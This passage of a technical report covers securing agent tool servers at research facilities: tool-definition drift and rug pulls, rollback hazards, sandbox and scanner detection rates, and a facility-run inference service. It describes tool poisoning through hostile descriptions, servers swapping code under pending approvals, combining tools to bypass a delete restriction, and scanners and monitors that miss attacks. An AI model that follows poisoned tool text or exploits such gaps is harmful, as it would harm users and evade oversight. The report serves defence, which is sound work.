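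Their rule would be a poor choice for a facility worried about tool poisoning, because it ignores descriptions, where attackers put much of their hostile text. The 807 requests that come only from changed descriptions or titles are worth keeping. The facility can instead save effort by approving each update as a whole. The 2,004 requests came from 565 updates, about 3.5 per update, so a reviewer would have at most 565 decisions to make. Pinning also lets the facility skip releases. If it reviewed each of the 39 servers once a quarter, it would make 13 decisions a month.

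### When a harness notices a change

A harness does not fetch the tool list before every call, so it may not notice a change immediately. The server sets how many milliseconds the harness may reuse a list for in a field called `ttlMs`. Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol has required this field and `cacheScope`, which specifies whether software between the harness and the server may store the list and reuse it for other users. Both fields are modelled on the rules that web browsers use for storing pages (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

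Suppose a harness fetches a list at 10:00 with a `ttlMs` of 300,000, or five minutes, and the maintainer changes a description at 10:01. The harness may keep using the old description until 10:05. The server can notify it of the change sooner if the harness has requested notifications, but these are optional.

A short delay is harmless when the old definition is good, but any delay keeps a hostile definition in use. The server's operator chooses how long the delay lasts, and the two fields allow a hostile operator to ask for a whole day. Because `ttlMs` is only a hint, a facility can set its own upper limit and clear stored lists when it withdraws a tool. Shared storage could spread a bad definition to many harnesses, but it also lets the facility check hashes for all of them in one place.

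The server's code, meanwhile, can change immediately, so a call that the model wrote using the old definition can reach the new code. Kim and Kang tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a made-up tool that used a default recipient if the call did not name one. While each call waited for permission, they updated the server to use a different default. All 12 calls went to the new recipient, even though the server had announced that its tool list had changed. A person who approved such a call would have approved something other than what happened. If the update changed the definition, the harness could prevent this by checking the definition's hash again just before it sends an approved call.

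### How often registry entries drift

Two studies measured how entries in the official MCP Registry change over time. Kraishan's census covered 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had several versions. Of those 8,900, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had changed the text or the destination while keeping the same identifiers. In the same group, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name.

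These figures do not measure attacks. A rewritten description counts as silent drift, even if the only change would be a corrected spelling mistake, and 36.4% of the servers had a rewritten description. Kraishan believes that most of the 370 moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a harness can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Kraishan therefore wants registries to treat a new host as a breaking change that needs fresh consent. There were only 370 such servers in eleven months, so a facility could have someone investigate each one that it uses.

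Kraishan also scanned the servers' source code for weaknesses. Servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a severe finding. This is only an association, and Kraishan favors the explanation that careless maintenance causes both. If so, freezing a server's entry would not improve its code, but frequent silent changes would still be an easy way to pick out servers for closer inspection.

Bharti followed the registry over time, using 120 observations between 30 April and 28 July 2026. On a typical day, about 1.47% of entries changed. It is tempting to work out from this how many will have changed after 30 days:

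1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%.

The measured figure was 11.9%. In practice, the same entries change repeatedly, but the formula assumes that each day's changes fall on entries regardless of whether they have changed before. If one of 100 entries changes every day and the others never do, the daily rate is 1% and the formula predicts that 26 entries will have changed after 30 days, but only one will have. In Bharti's data, the busiest 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes, and three-quarters never changed.

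Kraishan's 51.1% excludes servers with only one version. As a share of all 21,643 servers, it comes to 21%, close to the roughly 25% that changed in Bharti's data.

### Why watching the busiest entries is not enough

If a few servers account for most of the changes, a reviewer with little time might recheck only those. Bharti tested this by ranking servers by their past changes and counting how many of the servers whose descriptions later changed were in the top 5%. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught about 20% of the changed servers that were already listed at the time of the ranking, but only about 10% of all changed servers, including those that joined later.

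The ranking does help predict changes. A server whose description changed in the first half of the period had a 13.8% chance of another change in the second half, compared with 2.8% for the rest. But in one test, only 613 of 12,193 servers had any earlier description change. The top 5%, or 609 servers, took in nearly all of these, so the choice of any further servers would have been mostly arbitrary. New servers, which change most often, had no history to rank them by.

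Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and reviewing the whole catalogue at regular intervals. The registry had 2.04 description changes per 1,000 entries a day, so a catalogue of 500 public entries would see about one a day. A facility's catalogue might see fewer, because descriptions change less often as servers age. Among servers that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 3.6 to 0.7 changes per 1,000 entries a day. At the lower rate, 500 entries would produce about one change every three days.

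These changes are to the registry's own descriptions, which are limited to 100 characters, and not to the tool definitions that the model reads. Neither study tracked live definitions over time. One change a day is therefore a reasonable estimate of the work needed to keep catalogue text current, but it doesn't show how often a facility would have to review definitions.

### When a harmless edit makes the agent worse

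A change made without malice can also cause trouble, because models are sensitive to how a tool is described. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested edits to descriptions on ten models, and every edit in its main comparison made models use the tool more often than the original text did. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced the names of functions and arguments with meaningless labels such as `func_12`. Performance fell by only about 3% on tools with detailed descriptions, but to nearly zero on two sets of more generic tools. A good description can make up for a bad name, so registries have a practical reason to reject vague descriptions.

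Later experiments tested updates more directly. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed arguments, added outdated examples to descriptions and put similar tools in the list, without changing what the correct tool did. In a test of 300 conversations with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, these edits made 22 previously correct answers wrong. Heavier edits did the same to 45 answers in a second test of 200 requests. The added tools caused most of the errors, and changes to descriptions or schemas caused fewer on their own.

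In 65 of these 67 failures, the model had produced an invalid or incomplete call that an ordinary program could detect. When the program told the model what was wrong and let it try again, the model corrected 52 of the 67. Asking again without the explanation barely helped.

Longer tasks are harder to protect from tool changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* used a language model to update 123 real tool servers, with instructions to keep their old functions working. It then gave agents tasks that needed about four tool calls on average. After five rounds of updates, GPT-5.4's score for completing tasks fell from 7.23 out of 10 to 6.24, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell much less, from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points on average, updating a tool's description by 0.81, and removing a tool by only 0.13.

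One of the damaging edits looked like an improvement. A tool for finding train tickets accepted either a city's name or a station code, and the updated description explained that another tool could look up the codes. Before the update, the agent searched by city and found every train. Afterward, it looked up the codes first, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains. Every call was valid, so the kind of check that helped Qwen would not have caught the problem.

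Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentPerturb* that making a tool's description false reduced the success of one model, Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High, about four times as much as adding or removing a tool did. The tool still ran without errors, so the agent had no sign that it had misunderstood. The result may not hold for other models.

The experiments disagree about whether descriptions or extra tools matter more, probably because they changed descriptions in different ways. Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept the meaning the same, the updates in *MCPEvol-Bench* could suggest new ways of working, and Xu and colleagues introduced mistakes. New wording therefore seems less dangerous than new advice, though the two can be hard to separate. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) used a judge to check that reworded descriptions kept their meaning. Changing "predicts" to "estimates" passed, but another rewording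 changed a car's acceleration time to the time it takes to reach its maximum speed.

A facility can deal with this by keeping a small set of routine tasks and running them before it approves a new definition. For the beamline tool, one task might be to image a known feature on a reference sample and check that the agent aligned the sample first. Staff would also need to repeat the tasks when they add a neighbouring tool, since adding one can do as much harm as editing a definition.

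### Late security fixes

Pinning holds back good updates along with bad ones. A facility that had pinned the older version of the Git server or DBHub would have kept that version's security flaw until someone approved the new release. Since the definitions stayed the same, checking their hashes would not have shown that the update was urgent. A facility that pins its tools therefore needs a separate source of security warnings and a deadline for acting on them.

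The attacks in July 2026 give some idea of how long to wait before accepting a routine update. A one-day wait would have kept out the hostile PyPI packages. The facility would have had to hold every update, including security fixes, for three weeks to keep out the hostile skills on skills.sh by waiting alone. A short wait followed by a review of the changes seems better than a long wait without a review.

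Urgent fixes could go through a faster review, but an attacker can call any update urgent. The faster review should therefore save time by limiting how much the reviewer has to read. The facility could require a security fix to be a small change to the pinned code that adds no tools or permissions. If the maintainer offers the fix only as part of a large new release, staff could disable the affected tool while they review the release.

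### Returning to an older version

Rolling back to an older version can be unsafe even if someone has already approved it, because calls written for the newer version may still be waiting to run. Kim and Kang found an example in GitHub's own tool server. If a request to create a repository doesn't specify who can see it, version 1.4.0 makes it private and version 1.3.0 makes it public. A model that has read the newer definition can correctly leave the setting out for a private repository. If staff return to version 1.3.0 before the call runs, the server sends GitHub a request for a public repository.

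Kim and Kang reproduced this with unmodified versions of the server, capturing the requests locally to avoid creating real repositories. In a test with four copies of the server, every call held during the rollback specified a public repository. Calls that explicitly specified a private one were safe. A registry could reduce the risk by requiring tool authors to make security settings compulsory arguments, which leaves no default to change.

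They also compared ways of handling calls that were waiting during a rollback. The test used six calls, three that would stay private and three that would become public. Allowing a call to run only on the exact version it was written for stopped all six, while approving the older version for everything let all six through. Their own system checked each call against a summary of the server's code and allowed only the three that would stay private. However, six calls are a small test, and the system requires someone to write and review a profile of each server. For an instrument, stopping all six would usually be acceptable, because the agent can write the calls again.

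A beamline may have scans waiting for hours, so the order of the steps in a rollback matters. Staff would stop accepting new calls, let the running scan finish and cancel the waiting ones. They would then install the older version, clear the stored tool lists and let agents write fresh calls. Under ETDI, an older version triggers a local rule because an attacker might bring back a version with a known flaw. An authorised rollback would trigger the same rule, so the harness needs a way to tell the two apart, which a signed notice from the registry could provide.

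The agent may also perform less well after a rollback. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, three models scored between 4.1% and 12.3% lower on historical versions of real servers than on current ones. The routine tasks that staff run before an update are also worth running before a rollback, if the emergency leaves time.

A facility that uses a remote server can roll back only if the operator still runs the old version. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) advises operators to raise the major version number when a schema change would break existing uses, and to keep the old schema working during a transition. A facility could require this in its contract with a vendor. It could also write its own definitions for the vendor's service. Dunkel (2026), in *DADL*, proposes a format for this, in which an organisation describes each web service in a text file, keeps the files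 under version control and runs them all through one shared program. The vendor could then no longer change the descriptions the model reads, and staff could restore an old description in minutes, though they could not restore an old version of the service itself.

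## Whether sandbox tests find a bad tool before release

Pinning keeps a facility on the version its reviewers approved, which helps only if that version is good. The workshop wanted shared registries to include sandboxes for testing, but Hellert and colleagues do not describe the tests. Several studies from 2026 provide much of that detail and measure how many bad tools such tests find.

A test sandbox runs a tool with fake data and passwords, and staff want any bad behaviour to happen there so that they can record it. This differs from run-time isolation, which limits a tool in real use, even if both rely on the same software.

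Recording a tool's actions does not contain them. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, planted harmful changes in 31 real tool servers and ran each session in its own container so they could trace every recorded action to one session. They relied on fake credentials and harmless network addresses to prevent harm, rather than on the container, because a capable agent may escape from one. An escaped tool would therefore have nothing of value to steal.

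### Scanning the code and definitions

The test that takes the fewest resources is to scan a tool's code and definition without running the tool. The scanner looks for known patterns, such as a missing version number or an instruction to hide something from the user.

Kraishan ran one such scanner on 14,353 public servers, then checked its accuracy by labelling 294 of its findings and 120 files in which it had found nothing by hand. Of the 294 findings, 165 were real, which gives a precision (the share of findings that are real) of 0.56. Precision varied greatly with the type of problem.

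| Finding | Real, out of 42 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unpinned dependency: installs whatever version of another package is current | 39 | 0.93 |
| Token passthrough: forwards the user's credential to another service | 33 | 0.79 |
| Network access without a login | 30 | 0.71 |
| Unvalidated fetch: requests any web address it receives | 30 | 0.71 |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 16 | 0.38 |
| Broader permissions than the tool needs | 10 | 0.24 |
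| Command injection: input can run as a command | 7 | 0.17 |

The scanner did well when a single line of code showed the problem. Command injection depends on where text ends up, which pattern matching cannot trace. Kraishan suggests letting the precise alarms block a release automatically, and having other software trace the data behind the imprecise alarms before a person sees them.

The scanner reported at least one severe problem in 11.14% of the registry's servers, but correcting each problem type for the scanner's precision lowers this to about 7.6%. The share with command injection falls from 1.06% to 0.18%. The pooled precision of 0.56 slightly understates the scanner's performance because the sample gave rare and common problems equal weight. Weighting each type by the number of servers affected raises it to about 0.68.

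Missed problems may be the greater weakness. Kraishan found a real problem in 2 of the 120 unflagged files sampled (1.7%), and the scanner left more than 240,000 files unflagged. If the sample was typical, about 4,000 unflagged files contain a missed problem, which is more than the number of real problems among the scanner's 4,719 findings. The sample is too small for a firm estimate (the range is roughly 1,200 to 14,000), and one person did all the labelling.

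The same scanner found no tool poisoning. This suggests that blatant cases are rare in the official registry, but the scanner would have missed disguised ones. In tests by King and colleagues, a Cisco scanner that reads tool definitions caught 15.9% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 16.3%, which is about as good as flagging sessions at random. Much of the tampering was in the servers' code, which a definition scanner does not check.

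Scanners that examine tools one at a time also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose a server has one tool that runs commands but refuses to delete files, and another that writes files. An agent could use the second tool to write a script that deletes files, then run it with the first. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) built SCAN-MCP, a scanner that uses a language model to look for such combinations within a server. They checked its reports on 100 servers by hand and confirmed 19 flaws that involved several tools. None of the 19 appeared when they tried the last tool of each combination alone.

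SCAN-MCP's precision was 83%, compared with 51% for a language model reading the code without SCAN-MCP's checks, 37% for Tencent's A.I.G and 19% for Semgrep, a widely used pattern scanner. Some of the unconfirmed reports may be real, because the researchers lacked the logins or services needed to test them.

A tool's format can make the scan easier. In the format that Dunkel proposes, a definition names every web address the tool can contact, so a reviewer can list them all from the file. Definitions that contain program code carry a flag marking them for further review.

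### Installing and calling the tool

Next, staff install the tool while recording the files it opens, the programs it starts and the network addresses it contacts. Recording has to begin before installation, because malware like that in the Apiiro case can run before any tool call.

Staff can then compare the tool's behaviour with its description. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this for 33 public servers in *MCP-SandboxScan*. Four showed signs of network use that their descriptions did not mention, including a desktop configuration tool that tried to reach an outside host. Such a mismatch may be innocent, but the reviewer can ask the tool's author about it. Another 14 servers described network functions that they did not use during the test, so the test did not show how those functions behave.

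Staff then send the tool normal and malformed calls. For the imaginary `aps2idd.acquire_image`, they might request a valid region, then try a step of 0.1, a missing width, a word in place of a number and a region beyond the edge of the stage. The tool should reject each bad request without moving a motor. It should also report failures clearly. BAIT MCP, for example, returns an explanatory error if the scan queue is unreachable or the device does not exist. Staff could also cut the connection during a scan. Du and colleagues warn that an unanswered request may still have gone through, so an agent that repeats it could expose the sample twice.

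Tan and colleagues looked for leaks by planting unique marker values in files, settings and tool inputs, then searching the tools' replies for them. In a controlled trial with 30 small programs, this method caught 16 of the 18 bad ones and flagged none of the 12 harmless ones. Both misses involved network activity that left no trace in the program's output. Among the 33 public servers, 12 returned at least one marker, though sometimes a server was only repeating an invalid input in an error message. For safety, the test skipped tools that seemed likely to write, delete or run things. A facility with a disposable sandbox should test those too, since they can do the most damage.

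Many servers fail before a sandbox test can finish. Tan and colleagues could start and scan only 35 of 91 public repositories. The others failed to build, failed to start or timed out. A registry should record such tools as untested, not clean. It could also require tool authors to supply a working test setup with dummy credentials, which would prevent many of these failures.

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers by scanning their code and by running them. The scanner caught two, and the running test caught all nine. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the scanner could not read JavaScript, the language of the seven servers it missed, and the test included no safe servers. Five servers also got the same risk score, although their flaws ranged from a misleading name to outdated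 packages, so the score may reflect ordinary behavior that all five share when they run rather than their flaws.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, with 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that experts had judged safe. Its system analyses the code to find a likely flaw, then tries to trigger it through a real agent. It missed 7.7% of the vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms. Two older scanners missed 64% and 73%, with false-alarm rates of 43% and 25%. The new system took about 15 minutes per server. However, it looks for three kinds of accidental flaw, and a deliberately harmful server may contain none of them.

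### Trials with a real model

Calling a tool directly does not show how its description affects an agent. To test this, staff can give a real model the routine tasks they keep for checking updates, with and without the new tool in its list, and compare the calls it makes. The list should contain the tools the facility's scientists normally use. The comparison could reveal, for example, a file converter whose description makes the agent request coarser scans from the beamline tool.

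Each task needs many runs because a model's choices vary. If a hostile description changes the agent's behaviour in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 runs is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

It takes about 60 runs to raise this to 95%. Even then, someone has to recognise the changed call as a problem.

King and colleagues ran their tampered servers with Claude Haiku 4.5 and trained detectors on the recorded activity. The detectors caught over 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Combining the record of system activity with the agent's conversation generally worked better than using either alone.

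Those results count only attacks that visibly took effect. When the researchers also counted as attacks the sessions where the agent never used the tampered function, or used it without visible harm, the detectors' scores fell by 0.08 to 0.18. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless session, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A facility deciding whether to admit a tool also cares about tampering that had no visible effect in the test.

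Test results also depend on the models used. Sun and colleagues found that agents often corrected dangerous inputs before passing them to a tool. A test with a careful model can therefore miss a flaw that a less careful one would trigger, which is a reason to keep the direct calls. When Claude Haiku 4.5 designed the tests, the system triggered flaws in at most 2 of the 130 vulnerable servers because the model refused to help.

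### Simulated instruments

A live beamline is a poor place to test a tool for the first time, because some tools move hardware as soon as an agent calls them. Hellert and colleagues want facilities to check agents' actions first on digital twins, which are simulations of particular instruments that respond to commands much as the real ones would. The workshop accepted twins ranging from detailed physics models to "primitive simulations" that capture only the essential constraints.

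For the imaging tool, a primitive simulation could track the stage position, the shutter and the sample's total exposure, and return a stored image. Even without X-ray physics, it would catch a tool that goes past a travel limit, leaves the shutter open or scans one spot 50 times. A detailed twin could also calculate the image that a known sample should produce, so staff could check whether the tool had scanned the wrong region or smoothed away a feature. The twin would take much more work to build, and staff would have to update it whenever the instrument changed.

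A simulation may leave out problems that occur on real equipment. Motors stick, samples shift or degrade in the beam, detectors lose data, and other people send commands. The Bluesky Queue Server can't detect when an operator moves a motor by hand, so a simulation with a single user would overstate the protection the server provides. Adding a second simulated program that moves the same motor would make the test more realistic.

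Neither Hellert and colleagues nor Du and colleagues measure this gap. A facility could measure it by replaying, say, 100 logged scans in the simulation and comparing the positions, timings and images with the originals. The set should include failed scans, because any that the simulation completes without trouble show staff which faults it cannot represent.

The workshop's participants wanted demonstrations to move from simulation to live instruments. For a new imaging tool, that could mean read-only access to the beamline at first, then scans of a reference sample, with an operator approving each scan.

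### Conformance tests across sites

A tool that works at one beamline can fail at another with different equipment or settings. Conformance tests are a fixed set of requests with expected results that every site runs. Hellert and colleagues want these tests used to validate shared tool registries and to show that a workflow gives reproducible results at different facilities.

Each site's tests might image the same reference pattern and check that a step below the site's own limit is rejected, a scientist whose beam time has ended is refused, and every call is logged. If the tool sent positions in micrometres to a site whose control software uses millimetres, the test would fail at once. The tests would also make a central review more useful, because each site could check whether the reviewer's conclusions hold for its own harness and permissions.

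Passing the sandbox tests shows that a tool is compatible, but a malicious tool can be compatible too. If tool authors can read all the tests in advance, they can write a tool that passes them and does little else well. A registry could publish most of the tests, so that authors know what to aim for, and keep a few private.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate test raises mostly false alarms when few submissions are malicious. If a hypothetical registry receives 1,000 submissions, 10 of them malicious, a test that catches 90% of the malicious tools and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 9 malicious tools and about 50 harmless ones.

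- It flags 9 of the 10 malicious tools.
- It also flags 5% of the 990 harmless ones, or about 50.
- Of the 59 alarms, 9 are real, or about 15%.

More generally, if *p* is the share of submissions that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the test catches and *f* the share of harmless tools that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Researchers found that a third of a percent of public skills were malicious. At that rate, only about 6% of alarms would be real. The percentage might be even lower at a facility whose submissions come from its own staff.

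The test would still save a lot of work. If a thorough review takes two hours, reviewing the 59 flagged tools takes 118 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for all 1,000. A tool that passes has about a 1 in 940 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 100 before the test. But reviewers who see five or six false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss alarms. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the real ones, they will stop about seven malicious tools instead of nine.

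Many existing scanners do far worse than the hypothetical test. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) compared four detectors on agent skills from sources that were not in the trained detector's training data. The table applies the rates measured for these detectors, and for the definition scanner that King and colleagues tested, to the same 1,000 submissions.

| Detector | Malicious tools caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms |
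|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented test | 90% | 5% | 9 | 50 |
| Cisco definition scanner | 15.9% | 16.3% | 1.6 | 161 |
| Word-based classifier for skills | 95.6% | 62.4% | 9.6 | 618 |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% | 2.5 | 494 |
| Cisco skill scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.3 | 11 |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.55% | 0 | 5 |

The rates come from different test sets, so the table is only a rough guide to the work each detector would create. Sun and colleagues' system raised no false alarms on 130 safe servers, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.3%, or about 23 false alarms in 1,000 submissions.

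How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of general code scanners, counts missed flaws as much worse than false alarms. It gives 75 out of 100 to a scanner that finds 90% of flaws with 30% precision, and 42 to one that finds 40% with 90% precision. When Zha and colleagues turned off SCAN-MCP's filters, it produced 369 more reports and they confirmed 44 more flaws, about one for every eight extra reports. The extra checking may be worthwhile for a tool that moves motors but not for one that searches a logbook.

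A second test can reduce the number of false alarms. If it has the same rates as the first, examines only the flagged tools, and makes mistakes independently of the first, about eight malicious tools and two or three harmless ones remain flagged. Roughly three-quarters of the alarms are then real, but two malicious tools get through instead of one. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since two scanners that search for the same patterns tend to miss the same tools.

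### Harm that does not appear in the test

A sandbox test covers only what a tool does while the test runs. A tool may cause harm only after some time, with certain data, or when another service sends it an instruction. The harm need not be deliberate, since an analysis tool might work on every test image and fail on an unusually large one. Tan and colleagues therefore treat a leaked marker as evidence of a leak, but do not treat its absence as evidence of safety.

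Remote servers are even harder to test, because staff see only the replies the server sends during the test. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found 640 MCP servers on the public internet and could run its full set of tests on about 65% of them. It measured 41.6% turnover among the servers over three days, so many of its findings could soon have been out of date. It also had no independent record of which servers were flawed.

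Attackers can also revise a tool until a public scanner stops flagging it, so detection rates from a fixed collection of attacks are probably too high. The invented figure of 1 in 940 is probably too favourable as well, because it assumes that future attackers will be no better at avoiding the test than those in the collection.

### Testing again after release

Supporters of sandbox testing can reply that no single test has to catch everything if the facility retests a tool whenever it changes and keeps recording what the tool does in use. Retesting 50 servers at 15 minutes each would take only 12.5 hours. The facility would have to test remote servers on a schedule, because they can change without notice.

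*A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes such a schedule at a small company, Workloft. Every morning, the scan checks tool definitions for hostile text and compares their hashes with approved ones. It caught all 20 attacks its developers planted and raised no alarms on 42 real tools, but the developers chose both the attacks and the rules. They acknowledge that a definition already poisoned at the first scan could become the approved version. Five of their remote servers require a person to log in, so the unattended scan skips them.

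Monitoring a tool in use can reveal harm that depends on real data. King and colleagues designed their detectors to examine a session after it ends, so a facility could use the same kind of recording in the sandbox and at the beamline. But detection would come after the damage, which might be a stolen file or a ruined sample. Their method also needs agents to run in containers or something similar, and they leave agents inside desktop applications to future work. Monitoring therefore shortens the time a bad tool stays in use, but run-time limits still have to contain the damage it does before detection.

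### A trial of the tests themselves

None of these studies shows whether sandbox testing improves a facility's decisions. They measure scanners and detectors, but a registry also depends on a reviewer who reads the results and decides. A trial could measure this directly by mixing known bad tools with ordinary submissions and randomly assigning each tool to reviewers with or without the sandbox's results.

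People who have not seen the tests should write the bad tools, and some should have faults that matter to instruments, such as a doubled exposure or an image of the wrong region. The organisers would count the bad tools that each group approved, the good tools it rejected and the hours it spent. If reviewers alone miss 30% of bad tools and the sandbox reduces this to 10%, about 60 bad tools in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. One facility might struggle to write 120 convincing bad tools, but the ten facilities at the workshop could contribute a dozen each.

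## How facility-run inference works and how well it isolates users

Even when a facility tests its tools well, its agents still send the tools' output to an inference service. The workshop wanted facilities to run such services themselves. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), a supercomputing centre, has run one since July 2024 and formally launched it in May 2026. Collins (2026), in *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science*, calls it a "powerful and secure resource". To be secure, the service has to keep outsiders out and stop authorised users from seeing each other's work. ALCF has published much more about keeping outsiders out than about isolating users from each other.

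### From login to reply

The service runs on software called FIRST. *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software handles a request. For example, a visiting scientist's agent might need a model to choose the next scan.

1. The scientist logs in through Globus Auth, which accepts accounts from many institutions. The scientist's computer receives an access token, a string of characters that the harness sends with each request in place of a password.
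2. The request goes to the gateway, a program on a separate machine from the computing clusters. The gateway asks Globus whether the token is valid and which groups the scientist belongs to. Administrators can reserve certain models for certain groups.
3. The gateway checks the request's contents, applies rate limits and records the activity in a database.
4. The gateway sends the request to a cluster. To reach the cluster called Sophia, it uses Globus Compute, a service that runs functions on remote computers.
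5. On Sophia, a model server (usually the open-source program vLLM) gives the prompt to the model. The reply returns by the same route.

Ordinary users cannot contact Sophia's model servers directly, because only the gateway has the necessary credentials. The cluster runs only functions that administrators have registered, so users cannot submit their own programs.

Globus Compute runs on Amazon's cloud, so prompts for Sophia and the replies travel from Argonne to that cloud and back. Tanikanti and colleagues present FIRST as a way to use AI "without relying on commercial cloud infrastructure", which is true of the models, since they run at Argonne, but not of the relay. They do not say whether the relay can read the prompts and replies. A facility with data that must stay on its own network would need to find out.

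The gateway connects to two other clusters, Metis and Minerva, directly rather than through the relay, according to Salim's August 2026 training slides, *ALCF Inference Service*. However, according to ALCF's user guide as of June, Metis did not support tool calling, so an agent that needed tools had to use Sophia and the relay. Minerva may have changed this since.

*Deploying AI Inference Services at ALCF* (Tanikanti, Uram and colleagues, 2025) explains that the registered functions on Sophia all run from one ALCF service account. The cluster's operating system therefore treats every scientist as the same user and cannot help to keep them apart. Globus' *Multi-User Endpoints* describes an alternative that starts a separate process under each person's account. That would isolate users better, but a large model fills several processors, and few facilities would have enough of them to load a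 copy for each scientist.

### What a stolen token allows

An access token lasts 48 hours. The login script renews it automatically, but ALCF requires the scientist to log in again every 30 days. The script stores both the token and the means of renewing it in the scientist's home folder. A hostile tool that could read that folder could probably send requests in the scientist's name for weeks. Run-time isolation that hides the home folder would prevent this.

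Narrower tokens would limit the damage. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's S3M, a system that lets programs use the lab's supercomputers, issues tokens for a single project with strictly defined permissions. *Secure API-Driven Research Automation to Accelerate Scientific Discovery* (Skluzacek, Prentice and colleagues, 2025) reports that S3M checks every request against the project's allocation before acting on it.

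FIRST originally checked tokens with Globus on every request. It now caches recent checks and reuses connections, which together saved two seconds per request. Because of the caching, a token may keep working briefly after an administrator cancels it.

ALCF's *Addendum to Argonne National Laboratory’s Information Technology Access Agreement* (2026) forbids group accounts and account sharing, so a beamline team could not give its agent one login for every visitor to use. Each scientist would have to log in with their own account. This fits the workshop's idea that an agent acts for a particular person, but makes it harder to leave an agent running between visits.

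### Sharing the hardware

A processor can work on many users' requests at once. The vLLM server uses continuous batching, which adds new requests to the batch as earlier ones finish. Batching makes a shared service affordable, but it also puts different users' prompts in the same program's memory at the same time.

FIRST also has a batch mode for large jobs, such as describing thousands of genes. A user submits a file of up to 150,000 requests, and FIRST starts a separate job that loads the model for that file alone. This keeps the computation separate from other users' work. But the input and output files must be in one particular project's shared space or in a folder that anyone on the system can read. Batch mode may therefore be less private than ordinary requests for confidential data.

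*New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* (Woodie, 2026) reports that ALCF's catalogue has roughly 35 models, with about ten loaded at any time. ALCF reserves ten nodes (separate computers) in its Sophia cluster for inference. Five keep popular models loaded permanently, and the other five load models on request. The first request to an unloaded model may take 10 to 15 minutes, or longer if no node is free. ALCF unloads models loaded on request after two hours without use, or after 24 hours regardless of use.

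When one copy of a model has too much work, FIRST can start more copies on other nodes. It can also share work between clusters, which Tanikanti and colleagues call federation. In their trial with two Argonne clusters, Sophia and Polaris, the gateway looked first for a cluster where the model was already running or queued, then for one with free nodes. If it found neither, it used the first cluster on its list.

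Federation can shorten waits, but the user no longer chooses which machine receives the prompt. A scientist whose data may go only to certain systems should instead use one of the FIRST addresses that send requests to a single named cluster.

### Speed tests from 2025

Tanikanti and colleagues compared FIRST with sending requests directly to vLLM, using Llama 3.3 70B on one Sophia node.

| Test | Direct to vLLM | Through FIRST |
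|---|---|---|
| Median wait for a full reply, at one request a second | 3.0 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Median wait, with all 1,000 requests sent at once | 80.2 seconds | 46.9 seconds |
| Requests completed per second, with all sent at once | 5.8 | 9.2 |

Under light use, the gateway and relay roughly tripled the wait. An agent has to wait for each reply before it can act, so 20 model calls would take about two minutes longer. Under heavy use, FIRST was faster because the gateway queued requests so they didn't overwhelm vLLM.

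Running four copies of the model instead of one also raised throughput from 8.3 to 23.9 requests a second and cut the median wait from 54.5 seconds to 16.0. Throughput rose less than fourfold because Globus Compute could not distribute requests fast enough.

In another test, FIRST running Llama 3.1 8B completed 25.1 requests a second, while OpenAI's service running GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7. OpenAI may have been limiting the rate, so this is weak evidence of its capacity. The median response took 16.3 seconds on FIRST and 2.0 seconds on OpenAI's service. Response time matters more than throughput to a scientist using one agent.

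These results come from an old system. The tests used vLLM 0.8.2, from when vLLM's request handling could be a bottleneck, which probably explains some of FIRST's advantage under heavy use. By December 2025, the direct connection to Metis had also reduced waits considerably.

### The service in 2026

Salim lists far more hardware than the 2025 tests used.

| System | Nodes for inference | Processors per node | Connection from the gateway |
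|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 10 | 8 NVIDIA A100 | Through Globus Compute |
| Metis | 6 | 16 SambaNova SN40L | Direct |
| Minerva | 8 | 8 NVIDIA B200 | Direct |
| Tara | 672 | 4 NVIDIA GH200 | Not given |

Tara would greatly expand the service, since its processors have about 80 times the memory of Sophia's inference nodes. In July, ALCF's *AI Inference* still described Tara and Minerva as future additions. Salim's slides show Minerva, but not Tara, connected to the gateway.

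The models include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4, Meta's Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, and others trained for particular sciences. All the general-purpose models are open-weight. The service accepts both OpenAI and Anthropic request formats, so most harnesses can use it by changing only the API address.

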